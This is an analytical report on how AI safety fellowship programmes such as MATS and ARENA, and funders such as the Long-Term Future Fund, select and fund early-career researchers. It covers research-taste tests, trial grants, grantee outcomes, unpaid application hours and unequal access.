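Test scores had almost no correlation (0.03) with MATS's composite score. For these applicants, the composite predicted rankings about as well as the test did, with an AUC of 0.62. *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?*, another part of the analysis, reports that using both raised the AUC to 0.67, and concludes that no extra signal substantially improves on the composite. This conclusion understates the test's value, because adding the test to the composite raised the AUC by 0.045 (interval −0.005 to +0.095), while adding the composite to the test raised it by only 0.035. Two unrelated signals of this strength should together reach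 an AUC of about 0.68, close to the observed 0.67.

But as with the composite, the outcome here is mentors' choices, not later research. The scores may also have influenced those choices. Streams seem to have seen the scores, since the author credits streams with disregarding those of people who had misused AI.

The analysis had no mentors' ratings for this cohort because the programme was still running. When the ratings arrive, there may be too few to show whether the test predicts them. Streams ranked 103 of the people who took the test, and some of those were only on a waiting list. Even if all 103 had become fellows, the correlation between the test and mentors' ratings would have to be about 0.28 to have an 80% chance of being detected.

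If taste came mainly from doing research, people with high composites should have done better on the test, because half of the composite measures research skills. The correlation was near zero, at 0.03, with a confidence interval from about −0.07 to +0.13 for the 393 people. However, range restriction shrinks this correlation. If these applicants' composites varied half as much as those of the whole pool, the top of the interval would correspond to a correlation of about 0.25 among all applicants.

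So applicants with more research experience did at most slightly better on the test. This may be because taste depends less on experience than Nanda thinks, but it is at least as likely that the test measures general reasoning, which people can have before they do any research, or that the composite measures research experience badly.

### Exercises for improving taste

Olah thinks taste is hard to develop because testing an idea often takes months, so a researcher gets feedback on only a few ideas a year. His exercises are meant to provide more feedback, even if it is less reliable. In one, a researcher writes down a list of ideas, asks a respected mentor to rate each from 1 to 10, and discusses the ratings they still disagree with after thinking about them. In another, the researcher notices when someone else publishes an idea they once had and compares the result with what they expected.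 He also suggests interviewing researchers about how they choose problems, reading the history of science, and asking where one's own research community has been wrong.

Nanda similarly advises beginners to predict a mentor's answer before asking a question, then work out why the actual answer was different. He also tells them to guess a paper's results before reading them. Someone who makes five such predictions a week would get feedback on 60 of them in a twelve-week fellowship, but might find out only once, from the project itself, whether they had chosen a good problem.

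A mentor's verdict is useful only if the mentor has good taste. Otherwise, the fellow learns only to agree with the mentor. In a reply that Olah reprints, the AI researcher Christian Szegedy says that most of his research mistakes came from listening to criticism by mentors he respected. Olah sees a lot of truth in this but warns about survivorship bias, since people who ignored their mentors and failed are less likely to give advice. Having fellows predict the results of experiments avoids relying on a mentor's taste, because the results show whether the predictions were right.

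There is little evidence that any of this works. Olah believes his own taste has improved and that such exercises have helped the occasional person he mentored. At the end of the summer 2023 programme, MATS asked fellows how much it had improved their research abilities. The average answer was 6.9 out of 10 for changing research direction independently and 5.9 for developing a theory of change. Fellows answered only once, so the figures show how much they thought they had improved. MATS did ask fellows both before and after the research phase how well they understood the field's major research agendas, and the average rose by 1.75 points out of 10. But knowledge is only one part of taste, and there was no comparison group.

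Fellows' predictions would be a better measure. If they correctly predicted the results of 55% of experiments in the first half of a fellowship and 65% in the second, detecting the improvement would take about 370 predictions from each half, which 13 fellows could supply by making five each a week. The questions would have to be equally hard in both halves, so the programme should prepare them in advance and assign them in random order.

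### Telling detection from development

A programme may be able to detect taste and teach it too. Children grow a great deal between the ages of six and eighteen, but the tall ones at six still tend to be tall at eighteen. For selection, what matters is whether the order of applicants survives the training. Suppose that taste at the start has a standard deviation of 1, and that the amount people gain has a standard deviation of *g* and is unrelated to where they started. Then

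correlation between taste at the start and at the end = 1 / √(1 + *g*²)

If everyone gains the same amount, their ranking by taste doesn't change, however much they learn. If gains are unrelated to starting taste but vary as much as it did, the correlation between starting and later taste is 0.71. If gains vary three times as much, the correlation falls to 0.32, and a programme would do better to look for people who learn quickly than for people who start with good taste. The correlation would also be lower if the weakest starters gained the most.

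A programme could find out by testing fellows' research taste when they arrive, hiding the scores from mentors, and giving a comparable test at the end. Independent graders would then assess the research that fellows chose and led themselves over the following year or two. If arrival scores predicted the quality of that research, the programme could detect taste in beginners. About 90 fellows would be enough to detect a correlation of 0.3. If only the final scores predicted research quality, taste would matter but selectors couldn't usefully look for it in advance. Showing that the programme had taught taste would also require fellows' scores to rise more than those of similar people who hadn't attended.

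The test should separate taste from coding ability and field knowledge as far as possible. A programme could do this by giving beginners the same conditions as the human experts in *TasteVal* (2026), which compares experts with AI systems. All 24 experts used the same AI model to write their code, but they could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. Each was paid to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting, and those attempting the same task had equal time and computing budgets.

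As a cheaper first check, MATS could give its taste test to 64 mentors and 64 beginners, which is enough to detect a difference of half a standard deviation. If the mentors did no better, the test would probably not be measuring anything people learn from research. If they did clearly better, MATS should look closely at any beginner who scored as well as a typical mentor, even one with nothing else on their CV.

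## Small grants to unproven people

When a funder can't tell from applications which beginners have good judgment, it can pay more of them for a few months and keep funding those who do well. The money may support an independent project or upskilling, which means learning the skills that research requires. Nanda's paid trial phase follows the same logic, but most small grants go to people with no mentor. A small grant costs far more than a work test, so it has to reveal something the work test would miss.

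### When a trial beats stricter selection

Suppose a funder has $960,000 and 120 applicants, and that a year of full-time work costs $80,000, the rate at which the Long-Term Future Fund paid one independent researcher. The funder could spend the money in either of these ways:

- **Strict selection:** fund the best 12 applicants for 12 months.
- **Trial:** fund the best 24 for three months at $20,000 each, then continue with 8 of them for nine more months at $60,000 each.

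Both plans buy 144 months of work, so the better plan is the one with better researchers in the average month. Let *v* be the validity of the application, and *r* the correlation between trial results and later research quality among the 24 people in the trial. With bell curves and large numbers of applicants, the average quality per month, in standard deviations above the average applicant, is

strict selection = 1.75 × *v*

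trial = 1.40 × *v* + ½ × 1.09 × *r* × √(1 − 0.78*v*²)

The 1.40 is lower than the 1.75 because the trial takes the top 20% of applicants instead of the top 10%. The last term is the gain from continuing with the best third. It is halved because only half the months come after that choice. The square root is the spread of quality among people in the trial.

| Validity of application | Strict selection | Trial, *r* = 0 | Trial, *r* = 0.4 | Trial, *r* = 0.6 | *r* at which the plans are equal |
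|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.20 |
| 0.60 | 1.05 | 0.84 | 1.02 | 1.12 | 0.46 |

If the trial's results are uninformative, the funder has spent half its money on weaker applicants. With an application validity of 0.3, the trial is worth running if *r* is above 0.2. A funder whose applications predict performance better needs a much more informative trial.

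The trial helps less in finding the very best people, because it leaves only 8 long grants to give. Strict selection would fund about 1.5 of the six strongest applicants on average, while a trial with an *r* of 0.6 would keep about 1.9.

The calculation also assumes that people are as productive in their first three months as later. If everyone spends those months getting started, strict selection funds 108 productive months and the trial only 72. The trial then needs an *r* of about 0.35 even if an average applicant's research is worth nothing, and about 0.83 if an average month of research is worth as much as a one-standard-deviation difference in quality. This is a strong reason not to use three-month trials for people who still have to learn the basics.

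A funder should also try cheaper tests first. Paying all 120 applicants $50 an hour for a 12-hour research task would cost $72,000, less than one full grant. If the task has a validity of 0.3 and is unrelated to the rest of the application, the combined validity is 0.42, and strict selection reaches about 0.74, the same as the trial with an *r* of 0.6.

Nobody seems to have measured *r* for independent alignment research. The grades for MATS fellows' research plans agreed only weakly with mentors' ratings, which is a reason not to assume *r* is high, though a plan is a much smaller sample than three months of work.

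### Who gives these grants in 2026

The Long-Term Future Fund used to be one of the main sources of such grants. EA Funds, its parent organisation, counts more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million. In August 2026 the fund's managers announced that they were closing it. According to the fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, other funders had entered the field and the managers wanted to do other work. They had also found some of their favourite grants, including grants to individuals, legally awkward to make.

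About $0.9 million of the remaining money goes to the Transformative AI Fund, the new EA Funds programme that MATS now lists for applicants. The other $2.8 million, approximately, goes to existing applicants and other projects, mainly through Lightcone Commons, a new platform where several donors coordinate their grants. The Transformative AI Fund is therefore only a partial successor to the old fund. It has a new team, advised by the old fund's former head. The departing managers wanted a new name because they thought the old fund's record mostly reflected particular people's judgment.

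Individuals can apply to the new fund at any time, though EA Funds argues that the field already has many ways to develop people, including upskilling grants, but lacks new organisations. Someone who wants six months to study may therefore be less likely to get a grant from it than from the old fund.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, pays for graduate study, unpaid internships and independent study. Its *Career development and transition funding* gives the example of a recent physics PhD who wants six months to learn machine learning and try interpretability projects. Applicants write a proposal and a personal statement of up to 250 words each. In May 2026 Coefficient Giving began reviewing applications jointly with BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses and makes its own grants, though Coefficient Giving still makes the final decisions.

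Manifund, a platform for funding projects publicly, is helping with a new $1 million round of AI safety grants. Three of its regrantors (people it trusts to give away money) will do the initial review. Manifund's *Find funding fast* also describes a programme by Leo Gao, a former MATS mentor, who had made ten $10,000 grants and wanted unusual, ambitious ideas.

The total for Coefficient Giving's programme in the table below comes from Good Ventures' *Support for Career Development and Transitions*, and the totals for BlueDot come from BlueDot Impact's *Grants*.

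| Source | Size of grant | Total so far | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund (closing) | varied | just under $35M, 820+ grants | about $42,000 |
| Transformative AI Fund | typically under $150,000 | about $1M to start with | – |
| Coefficient Giving, career grants | no stated range | $7.5M, 2022–2025 | – |
| BlueDot, Rapid Grants | up to $20,000 | $4.3M, 1,359 grants | about $3,200 |
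| BlueDot, Career Transition Grants | $20,000–$200,000 | $5.3M, 84 grants | about $63,000 |
| Leo Gao's microgrants | $10,000 | $100,000, 10 grants | $10,000 |

Someone who applies to several of these funders won't always get independent opinions. Open Philanthropy supplied about 45% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022, and the fund's managers will help allocate its remaining money through Lightcone Commons.

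BlueDot's larger grants come closest to the two-stage plan. Grantees send weekly updates on what they have produced, what evidence they have gathered and how their thinking has changed. They also regularly discuss with BlueDot whether to continue, change or narrow their plan, according to BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants*. Coefficient Giving, by contrast, makes one-off career grants by default, so it does not use the first few months to decide whether to pay for more.

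### What grantees had already shown

Bergal, Zhang and colleagues report that the Long-Term Future Fund accepted 37.4% of applications from January 2022 to April 2023, and Zhang, Parikh and colleagues report 19.3% for the following 11 months. The Fund's managers often offered new, unproven grantees about 70% of their expected industry pay.

Zhang and colleagues explain the reasons for several grants:

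- **Gabriel Mukobi** received $40,680 for nine months of tuition support during a master's degree at Stanford. He had perfect undergraduate grades, had done technical alignment internships and had started Stanford's AI alignment group. Some managers doubted his proposed research, but didn't consider this critical for a grant meant to build skills. They thought he was better than the median MATS graduate at finding strategic directions and motivating himself. He later reported several publications and offers from four of six PhD programmes.
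- **Joshua Clymer** received $1,500 for computing. He had worked on building the AI safety field, but this was his first technical project. The managers liked it because it was cheap, tractable and addressed an obvious problem: whether a model trained to follow instructions on easy tasks also follows them on hard ones. He and his co-authors published a paper showing that it often doesn't.
- **Logan Smith** received $40,000 every six months for two years. One of these grants was for building language model tools to help alignment researchers, but the work that most impressed the fund was the sparse autoencoder research with Hoagy Cunningham, whom it also supported.

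Smith's case is the best argument for renewable grants, since a funder that held him strictly to his proposal might have missed his best work. But people disagree about how good that work was. A senior figure in technical AI safety told Zhang that Anthropic's research on the same method was much more valuable than Smith's, because it gave other researchers enough evidence to justify building on it.

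Mukobi was not really unproven, and his grant was 27 times as large as Clymer's. A small computing grant can let someone with a salary or a university place show research ability without the funder paying for months of living costs. BlueDot Impact began with grants of this kind. *We've given out USD50,000 in rapid grants* describes its first 77, which averaged about $650. Most paid for computing or model access, so that people could run evaluations, train small models or replicate safety research. The recipients were mostly participants or facilitators in BlueDot's courses, so it may already have seen some of their work.

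A grant can also help someone get a job where another organisation can assess their work. Bryce Cai, who had co-founded a biology software company, received three to six months of support from Coefficient Giving. He planned to start with introductory AI safety projects but instead took an internship at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. There he built a test of how well AI agents use protein design tools, and SecureBio then hired him. Cai estimates that his move would have taken several months longer without the grant, so the grant may mainly have sped it up.

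### What happened to grantees

The most careful public follow-up is Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), which reviews 23 grants at least two years after the fund made them. Sempere searched Google and two forums for each grantee, contacted very few people, and judged the results against what he thought could have been expected.

| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
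| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Forty-eight percent of the grants did at least as well as expected. If all six unknown cases were successes, the figure would be 74%. Sempere left out another five grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest.

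These figures are weak evidence about beginners in alignment research, because the grants also supported a YouTube channel and a community centre in Moscow, and there was no comparison group. Most usefully for selectors, Sempere observed that people who had already done the kind of work they applied to do seemed to do much better. He also found that some grantees with nothing online had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find, so a funder who judges a trial by a quick search will make mistakes.

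In another check, someone spent about 20 minutes looking up about 18 people who had received early-career grants from the fund. At least 14 were doing relevant work, and it was unclear whether the other four were. The 95% interval for 14 out of 18 is about 55% to 91%. Another commenter pointed out that people who win these grants are unusually persistent and accomplished, so many might have ended up in the field anyway.

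In 2023 a commenter asked the Long-Term Future Fund what share of upskilling grantees were doing useful work several years later. A fund manager replied that internal checks suggested the grants were often useful, and hoped to share data within months. The fund later commissioned some evaluations but was unhappy with the results, and it doesn't appear to have published a follow-up of these grants before announcing its closure. One former MATS fellow thought relatively little had come of the grants that many in their cohort received to continue their research.

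Coefficient Giving describes four past recipients, all of whom did well. If its career grants averaged $40,000, the $7.5 million would have funded nearly 190 people, and we can't tell from these four how the others did.

None of these follow-ups surveyed a defined group of grantees, so none has a response rate. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* describes a planned evaluation of the Transformative AI Fund in early 2027. By then its first grantees will have had only a few months to work, so the evaluation will be a better test of the fund's decisions than of its grantees' research.

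The old fund's records might make a much better study possible. At the end of 2022 the fund raised its bar because less money was available, and it estimated that the new bar would have excluded 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year. Some applicants were therefore rejected in 2023 with scores that would have won them a grant a year before. If the fund could find 60 of these applicants and 60 people who won grants in 2022 with similar scores, comparing their later work could detect a difference of about half a standard deviation. Changes in the job market between the two periods would complicate the comparison.

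### Whether early funding makes better researchers

Science funders have more applicants and better records. In *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity* (2011), Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren studied applications to the US National Institutes of Health from 1980 to 2000. They compared researchers just above and just below the funding cutoff, using a regression discontinuity design. A fellowship led to about one more publication over the next five years, an increase of about 20%.

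The effect of the NIH fellowships is modest, probably because many rejected applicants found other research posts. A beginner in alignment who is turned down may take an unrelated job instead, so a grant could matter more. But it could also achieve less, because NIH fellows work in a laboratory under a sponsor, while an independent grantee may have nobody to ask for help. The result doesn't show that reviewers can tell who will do well, since it measures only the effect of funding.

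Early funding can also make someone look more promising to the next funder. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) studied early-career grants in the Netherlands. Over the next eight years, applicants just above the cutoff received more than twice as much research funding as those just below it, a difference of over €180,000. This was partly because those who missed the cutoff applied less often for other grants. A funder shouldn't count a grantee's later grants as independent evidence that it chose well.

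### Where trials misjudge people or harm them

Independent work can fail for reasons that have little to do with ability. A beginner may choose a hopeless problem that a mentor would have rejected in a week, or become lonely and stop working. The managers who funded Mukobi thought a master's degree was less of a personal strain than independent research, because universities offer more social support. In the two-stage example, such problems add noise to the trial. If they double the variance of its results and are unrelated to ability, an *r* of 0.5 falls to about 0.35. The trial would still beat strict selection at an application validity of 0.3, but by much less. Giving every grantee the same modest amount of mentoring would reduce the noise and probably improve the research too.

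Short grants also favour work that looks finished after three months, so someone who needs a renewal has good reason to choose a safe experiment over a difficult theoretical question. One critic of current funding wants initial grants to last at least two years and require fewer outputs, while experienced researchers judge how the person's thinking develops. This may be right for theoretical work, because if three months of results reveal almost nothing, *r* is close to zero and the funder would do better to choose fewer people and pay them for longer. With experimental work, a funder can ask what the grantee tried, what failed and why they changed direction, as BlueDot partly does through weekly updates.

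A refused renewal can push someone out of the field. *Uncommon career advice*, by a former grantee who closed their AI safety organisation, compares it to being fired by someone you have never met. Several people told the former grantee that their experiences with funders had led them not to reapply, and in some cases to leave their work or the field. These people got in touch after the organisation announced its closure, so they aren't a typical sample. The former grantee advises funders to fund a project fully or reject it, rather than underfund it "to see how it goes".

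There is better evidence that rejection can drive people out. In *Early-career setback and future career impact* (2019), Wang, Jones and Wang compared junior scientists who narrowly won an NIH grant with those who narrowly missed one. A near miss raised the chance of disappearing permanently from the NIH system by more than 10 percentage points. But those who stayed later outperformed the narrow winners, and the departure of weaker researchers didn't seem to explain all the difference. So a narrow failure is weak evidence against someone, and funders should let people reapply after a failed trial.

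A funder can make a trial less harmful by saying at the start how many people it expects to keep funding and when it will decide. It could also pay everyone it drops for one more month. In the example, this would cost about $107,000 for 16 people, or 11% of the budget. The second decision also takes expert time. Lightspeed Grants, a predecessor of Lightcone Commons, distributed about $10 million. It paid five evaluators $20,000 each for one round, which took about eight months of staff time.

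Funders seldom publish failures, so other funders can't learn from them. Sempere kept his individual assessments private because a mistaken public judgment could seriously hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk. Grantees also ask for privacy. In the 11 months that Zhang and colleagues cover, 25 grantees asked the fund to anonymise its public reports about them and another 13 asked for no public report. But a funder can publish totals without naming anyone. The Transformative AI Fund plans to include its private grants in aggregated quarterly reports, starting before the end of 2026. For trial grants, the most useful figures would be how many people started, how many received further support, and what those with and without it were doing two years later.

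## Unpaid preparation and unequal access

A trial grant pays someone to show what they can do. Most other ways of judging unpublished applicants rely on work they have done in their own time, such as learning the tools, replicating a paper or answering a dozen essay questions. People have very different amounts of spare time, so a programme that selects on this work partly selects for people who had time to do it.

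### How many hours applicants spend

One applicant to MATS's 2024 round tracked 31 hours on the application. That included interviews with 12 mentors, nine of them in a single week, so most applicants probably spent less. A successful applicant to the autumn 2026 round estimated 35–40 hours: 2 on the general form, 4 on the tests, 20–25 on the stream questions, and 10 preparing for one interview. They thought a similar applicant could finish in about 24 hours by choosing fewer streams. Nanda's research task takes 12–20 hours, plus up to two for the summary.

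Deadlines can matter as much as the total hours required. The 2026 applicant had about a week for the tests and stream questions, and spent 24–29 hours on them while doing a software internship. So having a job doesn't rule people out, but someone who also looks after children in the evenings would find that week much harder.

Preparing to apply can take far longer. The 26 people who took ARENA, a London-based training course, in summer 2026 estimated that learning the material alone would have taken them 9.6 weeks on average, according to ARENA's report. That is about 380 hours of full-time study, or about nine months for someone with ten spare hours a week. Beginners may also have to pay for computing. BlueDot's first small grants, which mostly covered this, averaged about $650.

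MATS advises people to gain research experience before applying, through programmes such as SPAR, and to build technical skills. But courses that prepare people for fellowships can be about as selective as MATS. In 2026, ARENA had 571 applicants and made either 30 or 35 offers (its report gives both figures).

### The hours spent by unsuccessful applicants

The MATS selection analysis allows a rough estimate of how many applicants were unsuccessful after reaching each stage in summer 2026. *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that 804 of the 2,203 applicants got far enough to apply to streams. Streams tested, interviewed or ranked 519 people. There were 126 offers, so about 678 of those who could apply to streams were unsuccessful, including about 393 whom streams had tested, interviewed or ranked.

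| Work | Unsuccessful applicants | Assumed hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| General form | 2,077 | 1.5 (1 to 2) | 3,100 |
| Stream questions | 678 | 8 (3 to 20) | 5,400 |
| Research-taste test | about 325 | 1.5 | 500 |
| Five-hour engineering task | 81 | 5 | 400 |
| Interviews and preparation | 393 | 3 (1 to 10) | 1,200 |
| Total | | | about 11,000 (5,000 to 23,000) |

The hours for stream questions are the most uncertain part of the estimate. MATS has told applicants that a strong answer takes 45 to 90 minutes, so eight hours is enough for about seven answers. The estimate leaves out the coding test, and it counts 63 people on the waiting list as unsuccessful, though some may have got in later.

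Eleven thousand hours is nearly six years of full-time work, or about 85 hours for every offer MATS made. The third of unsuccessful applicants who reached the streams spent four-fifths of that time, nearly 13 hours each. The other 1,399 each spent an hour or two on the form.

A stream that gives every applicant a long task can add many hours of unpaid work. If 300 people applied to Nanda's stream and he invited 32 to the online phase, the other 268 would together have spent another 3,200 to 5,900 hours on the task.

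Preparation could easily take more time than all of this. If half the unsuccessful applicants had each done 100 hours of study or unpaid research they wouldn't otherwise have done, the total would be about 104,000 hours. Not all of that time would be wasted, because applicants could apply what they learned to other work. But people who have to earn money during those hours can't spend them preparing.

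### Who is left out

The clearest evidence of exclusion is in the programmes' own rules. According to MATS's *Summer 2025*, fellows must commit 40 hours a week, though MATS may accept 20 from exceptionally strong candidates with other responsibilities. Fellows who need a J-1 visa can't take part part-time in the United States. They can do so remotely or from the UK, but MATS doesn't provide visa support for London, and remote places depend mainly on the mentor. A parent in India who needs to work part-time would therefore have to be exceptionally strong and find a mentor willing to supervise them remotely. Anthropic's fellowship requires applicants to have the right to work in one of three countries.

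Eight of the 35 people ARENA selected in 2026 also could not attend because of "a mixture of personal circumstances". ARENA didn't report how many had problems with visas, jobs or family.

In its review of the winter 2023–24 programme, MATS reports the lowest stipend at which alumni said they would have attended. The average was $2,160 a month, and 35% said they would have attended without a stipend. Some explained that they had savings, other funding or a job to return to, and others mentioned the free housing and food. An unpaid fellowship could therefore still attract good people, but it would favour those with savings.

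MATS used this survey to justify cutting its stipend from $40 to $30 an hour, which paid for about 18 more places. It acknowledged that the survey couldn't include people who had stayed away because the stipend was too low, and it had heard of one such person. The current stipend of $6,400 a month equals $40 an hour on the same basis, so MATS has since reversed the cut, at least before adjusting for inflation. But the stipend starts only after someone is admitted, so it doesn't pay for their preparation.

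Earlier research experience didn't distinguish the most productive biomedical PhD students in the North Carolina study, although the study covered only admitted students and didn't separate paid from unpaid experience. Still, a programme that expects months of unpaid research may be excluding people without choosing better researchers.

Other effects are plausible but harder to establish. Applicants far from California or London may have to do interviews at night. People who don't read the field's forums may never hear about a programme, or may not know what its mentors want. ARENA advertises in "relatively narrow channels", such as the 80,000 Hours job board and its own mailing list, to reach people who already know something about AI safety. This probably saves time on unsuitable applications, but it must also miss some capable people, and ARENA gives no estimate of how many.

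### Who applies and who gets in

Male and female applicants to MATS have had similar success rates. *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?*, another part of the selection analysis, reports how many men and women met mentors' standard for admission, using an approximate measure for the first two rounds.

| Cohort | Women among applicants with known gender | Men who passed | Women who passed |
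|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | 24% | 8.2% | 11.1% |
| Summer 2025 | 27% | 7.0% | 5.3% |
| Winter 2026 | 29% | 9.3% | 10.2% |
| Summer 2026 | 31% | 8.3% | 7.0% |

Across all four rounds, 8.2% of men and 7.8% of women passed. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 2.4 percentage points in men's favour to 1.6 in women's, so a moderate gap in either direction is possible. Seven of the 70 applicants who described themselves as non-binary passed.

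Any large imbalance between men and women arises mostly before anyone applies. Selection could still be unfair despite equal pass rates, because women who expect a harsh reception may apply only if they are unusually strong. The rise in the share of women is uncertain, since the summer 2026 figures cover only 1,373 of the 2,203 applicants. At ARENA, seven of 26 participants in summer 2026 were women, compared with ten of 29 in the previous round. In groups this small, the drop could easily be due to chance.

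The evidence on ethnicity and country is much weaker. The selection analysis compares MATS applicants by race, but most groups are small and many answers are missing for winter 2026. ARENA's latest participants came from the UK, the EU, the United States, Canada, India and Argentina, but this doesn't show whether applicants from any of these places were less likely to be accepted.

Twelve of ARENA's 26 participants had or were working towards a doctorate, eight a master's degree and six a bachelor's. Eight already had experience in AI safety. ARENA describes this group as its most academically senior so far, and says that it isn't a true entry-level programme.

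### People who apply again

About a quarter of applicants for summer 2026 had applied to MATS before, and they did much better than newcomers. *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* gives the figures:

| | Returning | First-time |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 567 | 1,633 |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 15.2% | 6.2% |
| Empirical applicants who reached the streams | 278 | 513 |
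| Ranked by at least one stream | 25.9% | 14.6% |

Returning applicants made up 46% of everyone ranked. On the Empirical track, they were 1.6 times as likely as first-time applicants to reach the streams, and then 1.8 times as likely to be ranked. These figures come from the analysis itself, but they contradict its conclusion that most of the advantage arose in the earlier stages and that streams didn't view the two groups very differently. The average composites of the two groups when they reached the streams were 2.51 and 2.44, so the streams probably preferred returning applicants for something the composite hadn't measured.

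Applicants who reapply may have improved, learned how to apply, or been stronger from the beginning, since people who came close the first time have more reason to try again. Persistence is also useful in a researcher.

Applying a second time can reflect money as much as persistence. Most people can find an hour or two to fill in the form again, but many can't afford to spend the intervening six months on unpaid research. Two people may be equally determined, while only one has savings or parents who can pay the rent. Selectors shouldn't give credit for reapplying in itself, or treat a single application as a sign of low commitment.

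MATS asks applicants only whether they have applied before. It could match returning applicants to their earlier applications and check whether they scored well the first time. If it also asked how many hours they had spent since then on paid work and caring for others, it could check whether people with more free time improved more. Selectors should not see those answers.

### Whether demanding tasks open the door

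Programmes have a good argument for asking so much of applicants, since a person with no degree or famous employer can't compete on a CV but can do excellent work on a task. MATS also argues that it needs to distinguish carefully between strong applicants, because a few fellows account for most of its impact and mentors' time is scarce. It accepts that a hard application will discourage some promising people. Past applicants have told MATS the questions were fun and useful, though this feedback doesn't include people who were put off applying.

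Some evidence supports the programmes. Nanda's task has brought in people without obvious credentials, and people with modest CVs could do well on MATS's test of research taste. But the successful 2026 applicant with no machine learning on their CV had research papers in other fields and a software internship, so they are a better example of someone changing fields than someone without credentials.

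Many applicants never reach the demanding task. In summer 2026, about 60% of those who passed MATS's first screen went no further, mostly because of their composite scores, so they never answered a stream's questions, where a strong essay could have helped them. The argument is much stronger for Nanda's stream, where every applicant submits a piece of research.

Answering stream questions would have taken all 1,187 of those people about 9,500 more hours in total. The 90-minute taste test would have taken them about 1,800. For people with weak CVs, a short test before the main cutoff is therefore a better compromise than longer essays after it. The test would need supervision or some other protection against AI use.

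### What would make access fairer

Several remedies are fairly cheap compared with the fellowship. The figures below value applicants' time at $30 an hour and use the numbers from summer 2026.

| Remedy | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Pay everyone who takes the taste test | $17,700 |
| Pay everyone who reaches the streams for eight hours of answers | $193,000 |
| Give 100 beginners $650 each for computing | $65,000 |
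| Spend ten minutes on feedback for each person rejected by the streams | 113 staff hours |

Paying for the taste test would cost about as much as one fellow's twelve-week stipend. Paying for the stream answers would cost about eleven such stipends, which is harder to justify if it means accepting fewer people. Programmes should wait until after the first screen to pay, because otherwise people could submit AI-written answers just for the money. MATS already offers a paid work test to some shortlisted applicants for its separate Residency programme.

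A shorter first stage takes applicants almost no time, but it gives selectors less evidence, so they may rely more on credentials. Giving applicants two weeks instead of one for the second stage seems an easier choice. The amount of work stays the same, but people with jobs or children get another weekend to do it, and MATS takes about two months to evaluate applications anyway.

Programmes could also share applications. The 2024 applicant saved time by sending MATS a coding score from an earlier application to Anthropic. If three programmes accepted the same 12-hour task, an applicant to all three would save 24 hours. But one unlucky result would count against them at all three. Someone with a 50% chance at each programme has an 88% chance of passing at least one if the results are independent, but only a 50% chance if all three use the same grade. With the applicant's permission, programmes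 could reduce this problem by sharing the work and grading it separately.

Feedback can save people from preparing for the wrong thing. One rejected applicant collected rejection letters from about 20 organisations and found that nearly all the organisations encouraged people to reapply, while a few gave almost no advice. Nearly half recommended BlueDot, which is little help to someone who has already taken its courses. ML4Good, which runs introductory courses, has seven versions of its letter for different kinds of applicant. An applicant who reached MATS's third stage received detailed comments, largely generated by a language model, on their work test.

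Even automated feedback could tell applicants how close they came to being accepted. Someone in the bottom tenth might reconsider applying again, while someone who narrowly missed would know that another attempt was reasonable. Applicants in the middle would still need to know what to improve. Programmes have little incentive to discourage applicants, because a large pool gives them more choice and the applicants do most of the unpaid work. They may also worry about discouraging someone who would have turned out to be talented, or about legal complaints over a careless comment.

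Computing credits would help people who have time but can't pay for experiments. The maximum monthly computing budget for one MATS fellow would provide about 25 beginners with $650 each. People with full-time jobs or dependants would benefit more from paid part-time research, because credits don't give them more free time.

Regional programmes can reach people who can't travel or get a visa. A new hub in Lisbon, for example, invites people it rejects to monthly meetups and free online lectures. But regional programmes require teachers and mentors in more places, and participants lose some contact with established researchers. ARENA's participants rated being in its shared London office 9.4 out of 10, but that rating excludes people who couldn't get there. A regional programme also can't get its graduates a visa for the next job, so it will do more for access if mentors elsewhere agree to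 supervise them remotely.
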